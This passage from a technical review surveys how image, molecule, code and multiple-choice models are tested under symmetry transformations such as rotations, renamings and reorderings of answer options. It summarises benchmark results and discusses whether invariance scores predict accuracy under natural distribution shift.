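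Some networks can be used to detect a picture's orientation even though they weren't trained to do so. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues used the models behind their canonicaliser to compare how typical a picture looked before and after a 90-degree turn in either direction. This comparison distinguished upright pictures from the rest with 95% accuracy. The method works because those models are not invariant to rotation, which also harms naming.

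In more recent tests on other material, models' answers also favour one direction. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (July 2026) used four eye-test charts, one for each direction the symbols can point. Every model read 88% to 100% of the right-pointing symbols correctly. In its fast mode, Gemini read 11% of the left-pointing symbols correctly, 1.4% of those pointing down and none of those pointing up. Its average over the four charts is therefore between 25% and 28%, hardly better than the 25% it would get by always answering "right".

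Claude failed mainly on the upward symbols, and in its fast mode it read all of the downward ones. Grok scored between 54% and 64% on the three harder charts in its fast mode and at least 95.6% when it had time to reason. More computation therefore removed most of Grok's difficulty, whereas step-by-step reasoning did not do the same on RotBench's sideways photographs. However, an eye-test symbol is a much simpler picture, with only one feature to find.

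Models may also be able to detect a rotation without being able to measure it. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) tests models on objects that rotate between views. Nine open models averaged 84% when deciding only whether an object had rotated. They averaged 37% when comparing the rotation with 90 degrees and 39% when choosing a rough angle, where guessing would give 33%. People scored 93% and 89%. Commercial models scored higher but showed the same pattern.

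### Matching a picture with its rotated copy

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues showed multimodal models pairs of pictures and asked, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The second picture was a rotated copy of the first in half the cases and a rotated copy of a different picture in the rest.

The SERGE benchmark contains images with different amounts of detail. It has 200 each of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, showing seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars. It also has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, 52 handwritten English letters and 52 printed ones. The pictures of objects were rotated only by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that no empty corners appeared. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, which leaves no visible trace on a plain white background.

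The table gives each model's true-positive rate, the share of real matches for which the model output "yes", and its true-negative rate, the share of false matches for which it output "no".

| Pictures | GPT-5.2, true positives | GPT-5.2, true negatives | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true positives | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 100% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Cartoons | 96.3% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
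| Sketches | 84.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 99.8% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 80.9% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| Printed English letters | 53.4% | 95.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Handwritten English letters | 39.1% | 96.6% | 37.0% | 99.6% |

Nearly all the errors were missed matches, and this pattern was extreme in the smaller open models. Among photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted only 0.5% of the true matches and rejected all the false ones. Its overall accuracy was therefore 50%, the same as guessing, so accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that guesses from one that almost always answers "no".

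Rotation was also harder than a change of size. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy was 93% on photographs and 76% on characters when the second picture was rotated, compared with almost 100% and 83% when only its size changed.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the results to familiarity. On their account, a model recognises a dog in both photographs and labels them a match without comparing shapes. When it can't identify what is in the images, it has to rely on geometry, and it fails. Two observations support this. Models did better on familiar scripts such as Latin than on rare ones such as Grantha, and they were more accurate when asked whether two pictures contained the same object than when asked about rotation.

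Some results in the table don't fit this explanation. English letters are among the most familiar characters, yet both models accepted fewer than 40% of the true matches among handwritten ones. GPT-5.2 also accepted more of the true matches among characters from 50 scripts than among printed English letters. Part of that difference arises because it answered "yes" more readily for the 50 scripts, where it also accepted 19% of the false matches, compared with 5% for the printed letters.

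Colour may explain some of the gap between photographs and sketches. A quarter turn doesn't change a photograph's colours, and two different photographs rarely have the same mixture, so a program that only counted pixels of each colour could solve the photograph part of the benchmark without recognising any object. It would have much less information to use in sketches, which are black lines on white paper. A high matching score on photographs therefore doesn't prove that a model is good at naming objects.

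A few of the intended false matches may be true ones, since a printed Z looks much like an N after a quarter turn. Qiu and colleagues excluded pairs of the small and capital forms of one letter but describe no check for different letters that look alike after rotation. The effect on the scores must be small, because the models rejected at least 95% of the false matches among printed letters.

Some of the difficulty could arise in the image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. Qiu and colleagues compared the features that four encoders computed for a character before and after rotation. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and became less similar beyond that. DINOv2's changed most, while those of SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder changed less. But similar features were not enough for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which still accepted only 2% of true matches among the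 characters from 50 scripts.

Mason and colleagues looked for information about rotation inside the encoders, using a stricter task in which the false matches were mirror images. They generated 20,000 pairs of pictures for each of several kinds of subject, including block figures, words and fruit on a table. They then trained a small classifier on the features from each layer of each network to tell whether the second picture in a pair was a rotated or a mirrored version of the first. A network whose features were fully invariant to both rotation and mirroring would fail this test, even if it named objects well.

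The middle layers did better than the final ones in most networks. The ordinary vision transformer did worse than CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, perhaps because training on class labels alone rewards a network for discarding an object's pose. A masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, failed at every layer. For block figures under unrestricted rotations, only the largest version of DINOv3 succeeded at all, and only in one or two deep layers. These results show that the information is present in the features, but not that a model which uses the encoder can access it. The small classifiers were trained on exactly this task, and a multimodal model that receives only the final layer's features may lack information that the middle layers contained.

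The matching scores are for models from 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have successors, which may score higher.

### Predicting what a half turn would show

A person who sees the number 16 can work out that it would read 91 upside down. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether nine open multimodal models could do the same. The test used 342 strings of one to five characters that turn into other readable characters after a half turn. Each model had to read the original string, read the rotated string, and predict the rotated string from the original alone.

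Six of the nine models read more than 93% of both the original and the rotated strings. MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the best prediction score, at 6.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings in either form but predicted only 0.3%. Explaining the rule in the question, or asking the model to apply it step by step, did not reliably help.

The experimenters chose characters that look like ordinary upright characters when turned upside down, so a 16 becomes a 91, which is just as easy to read. The high reading scores therefore don't show that these models can read upside-down text. Predicting the reading after the turn is also a different skill from label invariance, because the correct reading changes with the turn and the model never sees the turned picture.

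The models had similar trouble when given the strings as plain text and asked what each would become after a half turn, so the weakness can't lie only in how they process pictures. When Qwen3.5-VL-9B predicted the rotated string, its internal features came close to those it had when reading that string, but its final answer still shifted towards the original.

On a smaller set of 68 picture pairs, such as drawings that show something else when turned upside down, prediction scores ranged from 9% to 26%. When the nine models had to choose the correct 180-degree rotation from four candidates, they got between 18% and 26% right, compared with 25% for random choice.

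## Tests from other symmetries: viewpoint, molecules, code and answer order

Rotating a photograph of a cup can turn the cup upside down, but it can't show the cup's base. To test a classifier on that view, a tester has to turn the cup itself. Molecules, programs and exam questions also have symmetries that act on something other than a grid of pixels. For each kind of data, the table gives the group of transformations (for code, the usual transformations) and how the correct output should change, if at all.

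| Data | Transformations | What they act on | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | rotations in three dimensions | the object or scene | class stays the same |
| Point clouds and molecules | rotations in three dimensions, renumbering | the list of coordinates | class and energy stay the same, forces rotate |
| Source code | renaming variables, reordering independent statements | the program text | behaviour stays the same |
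| Multiple-choice questions | permutations | the list of options | chosen text stays the same, its letter moves |

### Objects in unusual poses

A camera records only one side of a scene. Let c(s) be the photograph of a scene s. If the cup in scene s₁ has a crack on its far side and the cup in scene s₂ has none, their photographs can be identical, so c(s₁) = c(s₂). A half turn g around the vertical axis brings the crack into view, so c(gs₁) ≠ c(gs₂). The original photograph therefore doesn't determine what the rotated object looks like. Testers need either new photographs or a renderer, a program that draws pictures of three-dimensional computer models.

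The label stays the same when the viewpoint changes because an object's class doesn't depend on its orientation. But a view may show too little to identify the object. A cup seen from directly below looks like a disc, for example, so testers should check that people can name the object in each picture.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a renderer to test Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They bought about 100 computer models of objects found in traffic, such as fire trucks and school buses, and kept the 30 best. In ordinary views against a plain background, the network classified 83% of the objects correctly, compared with 77% for real ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures did not seriously hinder it. They then placed each object at random angles and positions. For the median object, the network was right on only 3.09% of the pictures.

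This figure reflects the object's apparent size as well as its orientation, because many of the random positions were far from the camera and most of the correct answers came from objects close to it. In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues isolated orientation. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one angle at a time, keeping the distance the same. The network failed on 69% of the pictures when the object turned around its vertical axis, and on 81% and 83% for the other two axes. The smallest rotation that caused a mistake was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, caused far fewer errors.

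Training on the failures helped mainly with the objects used in training. After further training on poses that had caused errors, another network's error rate on random poses of the training objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error rate on different objects from the same classes fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%.

Later networks did better. Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, report that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% when objects were in unusual poses instead of upright. The accuracy of the best network, which had trained on about 300 million pictures, fell by 14.5%.

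### People and models on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same test. They rendered 51 objects upright and in 180 random orientations, then used a strong network, EfficientNet, to select 147 pictures. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet classified correctly and, if there was one, a rotated view that it misclassified. Each picture came with two possible names, the correct one and a wrong one based on EfficientNet's guesses.

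Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other half saw it for 150. A flickering pattern immediately followed each picture to interrupt further visual processing. All participants then repeated the test with no time limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
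| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

These percentages overstate the models' ability because a guess between two options is right half the time. If a viewer knows the answer for a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 67.1% therefore corresponds to knowing only 34% of the answers, compared with 98% for people without a time limit.

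The selection of pictures was biased against the networks, since EfficientNet had misclassified almost half of the rotated views. The five networks tested, which did not include EfficientNet, classified 54% of those views correctly. But they classified only 80% correctly among the views that EfficientNet had got right, where people with unlimited time were nearly perfect. So the selection explains only part of the gap between the networks and people.

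Limiting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy on unusual poses to roughly the networks' level. Ollikka and colleagues therefore asked whether hurried people fail on the same pictures as networks. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two viewers are each right on 70% of the pictures. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they match on 58%. If they actually match on 79%, then

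κ = (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5

The networks' errors matched each other's significantly more than they matched people's, so people and networks could be equally accurate but find different views difficult. The networks labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it even in 40 milliseconds.

The Gemini models were the exception, with scores on unusual poses close to those of people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues could not explain why. Google may have trained the models on more pictures of rotated objects, or on the test objects themselves, since computer models of those objects were available online. Rephrasing the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the views that had fooled EfficientNet.

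The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but all its models date from 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer models measure related skills instead of object naming. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well networks such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 mark the parts of a picture, given example views. The networks typically did worse as the new viewpoint moved further from the examples. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can combine several views of a scene. In its main three-dimensional setting, scores ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are clearly better at this harder task, but a model that fails it could still name all the objects correctly.

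### Point clouds and molecules

Rotation is simpler when a file contains the coordinates of every point, because no points are hidden and no pixels need interpolating. The tester multiplies each point by a rotation matrix R, and the result is exact apart from rounding error.

The label carries over because rotation doesn't change distances. For any two points x and y,

|Rx − Ry| = |R(x − y)| = |x − y|

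The energy of an isolated molecule depends only on how its atoms are arranged relative to each other, so rotating the molecule doesn't change its energy. For example, a water molecule might have its oxygen atom at (0, 0, 0) and its hydrogen atoms at (0.96, 0, 0) and (−0.24, 0.93, 0), measured in ångströms. A quarter turn about the z axis moves the hydrogens to (0, 0.96, 0) and (−0.93, −0.24, 0), but they are still 1.52 ångströms apart and each is still 0.96 ångströms from the oxygen. Rotating an object stored as a point cloud doesn't change its class either.

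The tester has to rotate everything that affects the label. An external electric field sets a preferred direction, so rotating only the molecule can change its energy. Similarly, a molecule on a catalyst has to rotate with the surface beneath it.

Forces on the atoms are equivariant, meaning they rotate with the molecule. To test a model f that predicts them, the tester applies a rotation R to the molecule x, runs the model, rotates the predicted forces back, and compares the result, R⁻¹f(Rx), with f(x). The two will rarely match exactly, so the tester should set a tolerance slightly above the rounding error.

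Renumbering the atoms in a molecule gives another test. A file can list the three atoms of water in six orders, all describing the same molecule. A model that adds up one contribution per atom gives the same total for all six if each contribution is independent of the numbering. A model that reads the list as text may give different answers for different orders. If a model predicts the force on each atom, the tester has to put the forces back in the original order before comparing them.

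Mirroring also preserves all distances, but it can change the label. For example, one mirror-image form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. So a tester can mirror molecules when the label is energy but not when it is smell.

These tests matter because standard collections such as ModelNet40 and QM9 store most objects in preferred orientations, so an ordinary test set can't show whether a model depends on them. Lawrence and colleagues, for example, aligned molecules' dipole moments with the z axis. Suppose all the dipoles have length d and a model always predicts a vector of that length along the z axis. Its error on the aligned molecules is zero. After a random rotation, the true vector makes an angle θ with the z axis, and the squared error is 2d²(1 − cos θ). The average of cos θ over all directions is zero, so the mean squared error is 2d². A model that always predicted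 a zero dipole would have a lower mean squared error of d².

A model without built-in symmetry doesn't necessarily fail, though. The blood-clot emulator Erwin had trouble with new rotations, but the point-cloud transformers of Santos-Escriche and colleagues mostly did not.

### Source code

Two programs that look different can do the same thing. If a program begins with `x = 2` and `y = 4`, swapping these two lines does not change what it computes. Labels that depend only on behaviour, such as whether the program contains a bug, stay the same after the swap, though a label for coding style might change.

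Reordering is safe only if no statement moves ahead of something it depends on. In the program `a = 2`, `b = a + 1`, `d = 5`, the last line can move anywhere, but swapping the first two lines breaks the program because `b` would be computed before `a` has a value. If `d = 5` is moved to the middle, swapping the first two lines is harmless. Whether "swap the first two lines" preserves behaviour therefore depends on the program, so the safe reorderings don't automatically form a group.

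Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, define a smaller set that does. They draw a graph with a node for each statement and an arrow from each statement to any that depends on it, and accept only reorderings that leave the pattern of arrows unchanged. In `x = 2`, `y = 4`, `z = x + y`, arrows run from lines 1 and 2 to line 3, and swapping the first two lines doesn't change that. The program with `d = 5` has a single arrow, from line 1 to line 2, and every reordering changes this pattern, even the harmless ones. The group is safe, but Pei and colleagues say that it doesn't include all code symmetries.

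They used these reorderings to test models that predict a function's name from its code. The table gives the share of predictions that changed and the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and wrong answers.

| Model | Predictions changed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| CodeLlama | 18% | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| WizardCoder | 14% | 33.9 | 34.6 |
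| GGNN | 7% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Accuracy hardly changed for any of the models, although GPT-4 changed almost half of its answers. Gains on some functions must have offset losses on others. GGNN, a network that works on graphs, had the most stable predictions in the table, but almost none were right.

Reordering instructions can also lower accuracy. For PalmTree, a model that analyses compiled programs, it changed 24% of predictions about the types of a function's inputs and lowered the F1 score from 0.59 to 0.41. This matters for security software because someone writing malware could reorder its instructions to avoid detection.

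Renaming variables is another symmetry, which Pei and colleagues describe as a permutation of the whole vocabulary of names. This avoids the common mistake of merging two variables. If a tester changes every `total` to `count` in a program that already uses `count`, the two become one variable and the program may break. Swapping the two names everywhere keeps the variables separate, and a second swap restores the original program.

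In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested whether newer models could predict what a short Python program returns. In one version, they replaced the names in the program with common ones taken from other projects. In another, they rewrote the code, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding code that has no effect. They ran each new program to check that its output was unchanged.

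| Model | Original programs | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | about 76% | about 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 67.8% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.2's 23-point loss from renaming may overstate its failure of invariance. In another experiment in the same paper, Spiess and colleagues changed only the programs' inputs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. Changing the inputs is not a symmetry, because it also changes the correct output. The training data may have contained the benchmark's original questions and answers, in which case almost any change would lower the score. Measured from 79.6%, the loss due to renaming would be only about 3 points. The default settings may also have contributed, since the smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 96.6% on the new inputs.

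Names in code can mislead a model even though they don't affect the computation. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models that write checks for hardware designs. Replacing names with neutral ones raised the overall accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 percentage points, perhaps by removing misleading hints, but the model also failed 19.5% of the cases it had previously got right. Adding redundant brackets did more damage, with losses of 27.0% for this model and 21.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

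Some edits described as "semantics-preserving" are not symmetries in the strict sense. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) uses eight such edits to test programs that repair code. One edit, swapping the two sides of an `==` comparison, is its own inverse. Another adds a line that prints the word "log". This leaves the returned value alone but adds to the printed output, so the tester has to know whether the label describes the returned value or the output.

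### The order of answer options

In a multiple-choice question, the permutation reorders the options but leaves the letters A to D in place. Suppose the options are A cup, B bell, C spoon and D plate, and "cup" is correct. Moving each option down one place and the last to the top gives A plate, B cup, C bell and D spoon, so the correct letter is now B. If a model outputs A both times, it has chosen "cup" and then "plate". The tester finds this by applying the inverse permutation, which maps the second A to D, the original letter for "plate".

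Some questions don't have this symmetry. An option such as "both A and C" refers to other options by letter, so moving them changes its meaning, and "none of the above" has to stay last. Testers should rewrite or remove such questions.

Trying all 24 orders of four options is feasible, but 12 options have 479 million orders. For short lists, *Maya a1* (2026) uses only the cyclic rotations, in which each option appears once in every position, so four options need only four runs. These four rotations form a group with the same structure as the quarter turns. Rotations mostly keep the same options next to each other, so they can't show whether an answer depends on which option comes just before it. For longer lists, *Maya a1* draws permutations at random.

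*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the correct answer in position A for every question, then repeats the test with B, C and D. A model that always outputs A would score 100% in the first run and 0% in the others. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) divides the accuracy in the worst position by the accuracy in the best, so a ratio of 1 means that position has no effect on accuracy. On questions about where things are in pictures, LLaVA models had ratios between 0.33 and 0.67 and did best when the correct answer came first. Qwen models had ratios of at least 0.85.

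Many language models choose some of their words at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) corrects for this by asking each question six times in different orders and also repeatedly in the same order. It then subtracts one rate of changed answers from the other:

Δ = (rate with different orders) − (rate with the same order)

If 12% of answers change when the order changes and 5% change when the question is repeated in the same order, only 7 percentage points are due to order. Repeating unchanged inputs would also be useful in the code tests, because randomness in GPT-4's output could account for some of its changed predictions.

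Position bias may be hard to see in very accurate models. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tested four commercial models on every answer order and could detect a bias only when their accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. If a model gets nearly everything right, position can cause few errors, so finding no bias on easy questions is weak evidence that the model would show none on harder ones.

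Voting over several orders can reduce the bias. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers. On 50 test questions it chose D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly over the four letters. With only one order, the developers could not tell whether the cause was the letter D or the last position. They had the system answer again with the options in other orders and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but that is only four more correct answers, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. D was still the most common choice.

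A permutation test can't detect a shortcut that doesn't depend on order. For example, if the correct option is always the longest, a model can pick it without reading the question, wherever it appears. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) looked for such clues in legal exams by giving models the options without the questions. It placed the correct answer in each of the four positions for 400 items. Average scores stayed within 2.2 percentage points of those for a single order, so position did not explain the models' success at guessing. A model could answer consistently under every permutation and still rely entirely on clues in the wording. Similarly, a classifier that identifies cups in photographs by the colour of the table would pass every quarter-turn test.

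### Why paraphrases need separate checks

Testers also reword questions or change the style of a text or picture. People often call these changes "meaning-preserving" too, but unlike permutations, they aren't guaranteed to preserve meaning. A permutation of four options has an exact inverse that restores the original question, whereas rewriting a formal sentence in plainer words and then making it formal again usually produces a third sentence. Without inverses, the rewordings don't form a group, so there is no orbit to sample uniformly.

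A label is safe under a transformation when anyone can work out from a rule that the answer stays the same. One such rule is that reordering the options doesn't change which one is true. The transformation doesn't need an exact inverse. Pei and colleagues point out that inserting and deleting code are not invertible, yet a compiler can remove a line that never runs without changing what the program does. Having an inverse isn't enough either, since a half turn is invertible but changes a 6 into a 9.

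Paraphrases have no such rule. "All the cups are not broken" can mean that every cup is intact or that some are, and rewording it means choosing one. Small shifts in meaning can also add up when a program repeatedly paraphrases its own output. Style changes can alter the correct label too. Redrawing a photograph as a sketch may remove the detail that distinguishes two species of moth, and making an angry review polite may change the sentiment that a classifier is supposed to detect. Testers who use paraphrases or style changes need people to check the new labels, at least on a sample, and should count any wrong labels as errors in the test before blaming the model.

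## Whether symmetry tests predict behaviour under natural shift

People use symmetry scores to support two claims. One is that the transformed inputs occur in use, so a classifier that gets sideways cups wrong will make the same errors for its users. The other is that a classifier with a good score will also handle changes the test didn't generate, such as a new camera or another hospital's slides. Either claim can be true without the other. A street camera may never record an upside-down car, but accuracy on upside-down cars could still indicate how well its software handles snow.

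### Which orientations occur in use

It is easy to show that rotated inputs are realistic for tissue slides, because tissue has no right way up. The same is true of most other microscope images. Satellite images have no fixed upright either, although their shadows vary less because many satellites pass over a place at about the same time each day. A camera on a robot's wrist turns with the wrist, so it can photograph the same cup from many angles within a minute.

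A camera fixed to a car stays within a few degrees of level unless the car crashes or someone mounts the camera wrongly. So for street scenes, a test with 5-degree tilts is more realistic than one with half turns. For phone photos, the realistic range of rotation is between these two, because people hold phones sideways and photograph things on tables from above.

### Weighting each angle by its frequency

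Let a(g) be a classifier's accuracy on pictures transformed by g, and w(g) the share of pictures in use that have that orientation. The expected accuracy in use is

Σ w(g) a(g), summed over all g in G

Orbit-average accuracy weights every transformation equally. Suppose classifier A is right on 90% of upright pictures and on 60% in each of the other three orientations. Classifier B, which was trained on rotated copies, is right on 84% in every orientation. The table shows their expected accuracy for three invented shares of upright pictures.

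| Setting | Share upright | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 25% | 67.5% | 84% |
| Phone photographs | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| Street camera | 99% | 89.7% | 84% |

B is much better for tissue slides, and A is better for the other two uses. The two classifiers are equally accurate when 80% of the pictures are upright. Someone choosing between them by a symmetry test with equal weights would have picked B for all three uses.

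Measuring the real shares can take little work. If 20 out of 200 phone photographs are not upright, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 10 ± 4.2 percentage points. A's expected accuracy changes by only 0.3 points for each point of change in that share, so the uncertainty about orientation makes A's expected accuracy uncertain by about 1.2 points either way.

This calculation assumes that a picture's orientation is unrelated to its content. In practice, many sideways photographs may be of documents on desks, in which case accuracy on rotated cups is a poor guide to accuracy on those photographs. Testers can check this by labelling some real sideways photographs and comparing the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on generated ones. A rare orientation may also deserve more weight than its frequency suggests if errors on it are dangerous.

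### Orientation effects on tissue slides

Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, measured how much orientation matters when software classifies small patches of stained tissue. They compared nine networks pretrained on tissue with six general-purpose image networks on four collections of labelled patches. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features, then compared the label it gave each patch as stored with the label obtained by averaging its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the patch.

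The two labels agreed for 97.0% of patches with the tissue networks and 91.2% with the general ones. Averaging raised accuracy (with every class counted equally) by only 0.30 percentage points for the tissue networks and 1.28 for the general ones, partly because it also made some correct labels wrong. Across all the networks and collections, it corrected 1.6 labels for every one it made wrong. Few of the tissue networks' errors therefore seem to depend on orientation.

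Colour affected accuracy far more. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes, and the shades differ, so many programs first adjust the colours to a common standard (stain normalisation). On one collection of bowel tissue, the tissue networks' average accuracy was 94.0% with this step and 86.9% without it. Averaging over the eight versions raised accuracy by about 0.3 points in both cases. A classifier could therefore give the same label to all eight versions of every patch and still lose about 7 points because of differences in staining.

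Doctors usually need a result for a whole slide, which contains hundreds or thousands of patches. Chen, Foit and colleagues trained slide classifiers on lymph-node slides from four medical centres and tested them on slides from a fifth, which used a scanner absent from the training data. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a slide with disease above one without. With 95% confidence, averaging over the eight versions changed this probability by no more than 0.003. They attribute this to combining so many patches, which already cancels most of the small changes caused by orientation.

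All of this evidence comes from archived slides. It shows how orientation affects the software's classification of realistic images, but a clinic using the software may also face scanning faults and unusual cases that the archives lack.

### Rotation invariance and accuracy on new datasets

The strongest evidence that symmetry scores predict accuracy under other shifts comes from Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. They tested 150 image classifiers, from old convolutional networks to vision transformers, and scored each by a measure they call effective invariance. It compares the upright picture with the same picture after a turn of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. If the labels differ, the score is 0. If they match, the score is

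√(p · p′)

where p and p′ are the classifier's confidence in that label before and after the turn. Suppose a classifier outputs "cup" with confidence 0.81 for the upright picture. After the three turns it outputs "cup" with 0.49, "bell" with 0.70 and "cup" with 0.64. The scores are 0.63, 0 and 0.72, and their average is 0.45. The correct label plays no part in the calculation. A classifier's overall score is the average over all test pictures.

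Deng and colleagues then compared this score with accuracy. On ImageNet's validation photographs, the correlation across the 150 classifiers was 0.929, where 1 would mean that they all lie exactly on a rising straight line. They calculated this after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. The correlation was similar on collections that differ from the training data, such as sketches and artworks. A supplement to their paper *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* reports 0.982 for ObjectNet and 0.902 for 30 classifiers of animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, where the camera angle, lighting and background differ from those in training.

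For these correlations, Deng and colleagues measured invariance and accuracy on the same pictures. They obtained the ObjectNet result by rotating ObjectNet's own photographs, so the correlation of 0.982 may not hold for a tester who rotates only ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The method is more useful when unlabelled pictures from the new setting are available. For each of three classifiers, Deng and colleagues also measured effective invariance and accuracy on versions of ImageNet with different kinds and amounts of blur, noise and other damage. The correlation between the two was above 0.93 for all three classifiers. An engineer could therefore measure effective invariance by rotating the pictures a classifier receives, and treat a drop as a warning that accuracy may be falling too.

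The result also depends on how one measures invariance. The table compares effective invariance with two simpler measures by their correlation with accuracy. In the last column, a smaller drop means more invariance, so a perfect correlation would be −1.

| Test pictures | Effective invariance | Share of labels that stay the same | Drop in accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.929 | 0.957 | −0.862 |
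| Artworks and other renditions | 0.928 | 0.882 | −0.172 |
| Photographs chosen to fool a network | 0.910 | 0.885 | −0.356 |
| Sketches | 0.915 | 0.767 | −0.131 |

Many symmetry tests report the drop in accuracy, but this drop predicted almost nothing about how classifiers behaved on the shifted collections. One likely reason is that a poor classifier, like the weaker models in the robot scenes, has little accuracy to lose. For example, a classifier that falls from 10% to 6% loses fewer points than one that falls from 60% to 45%.

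### Why correlation does not show that invariance helps

A correlation across classifiers does not show that making a classifier more invariant will make it more accurate. Large and varied training sets probably improve both. In Deng and colleagues' results, classifiers trained on extra data tended to score high on invariance and accuracy. For ObjectNet, the correlation was almost as high (0.964) when they removed the colour from pictures as when they rotated them. Since the two changes have little in common, both invariance scores may largely reflect the general quality of the classifier.

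Confidence may also contribute to the correlation with accuracy, because it is part of effective invariance and good classifiers are often confident. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the share of predicted labels that stay the same does not use confidence and still correlates with accuracy. In the supplement, average confidence alone does not correlate strongly with accuracy.

The tissue study suggests how better classifiers can give more consistent labels without more invariant features. Chen, Foit and colleagues measured how similar a patch's features were across its eight versions. The average was almost the same for tissue networks (0.953) and general ones (0.942), on a scale where 1 means that the features all point in the same direction. But the tissue networks placed patches further from the boundaries between classes, so a change of the same size was less likely to push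 a patch across one. In the collection with the most classes, the eight versions lay close to or across a boundary for 9.9% of patches with the tissue networks and 33.9% with the general ones.

A test of features alone can therefore mislead. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (2024) rotated tissue patches in steps of 15 degrees and looked up the ten most similar patches before and after each rotation. On average, only 53% of these neighbours stayed the same for the network Virchow, the lowest figure of all the networks tested. Yet Chen, Foit and colleagues also tested Virchow, and their tissue networks' labels agreed with the averaged ones for at least 91.8% of patches in every collection. The two tests used different angles, which may explain part of the difference. The 2024 paper suggests that angles between multiples of 90 degrees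 were harder because they changed the corners of the patches.

Testing whether invariance causes accuracy requires changing the invariance without changing the rest of the network. Averaging over all eight versions does this by making the labels exactly invariant. As described above, it raised accuracy slightly on patches and had no measurable effect on slides from a new medical centre. Both effects are much smaller than one might expect from correlations above 0.9.

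Deng and colleagues compared 14 versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained on heavily altered pictures with three trained on more real ones. All 17 followed the general trend on ImageNet and on artworks, but only the three trained on more real pictures followed it on the photographs chosen to fool a network. They also warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not fit the trend at all.

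### Synthetic changes and natural shifts

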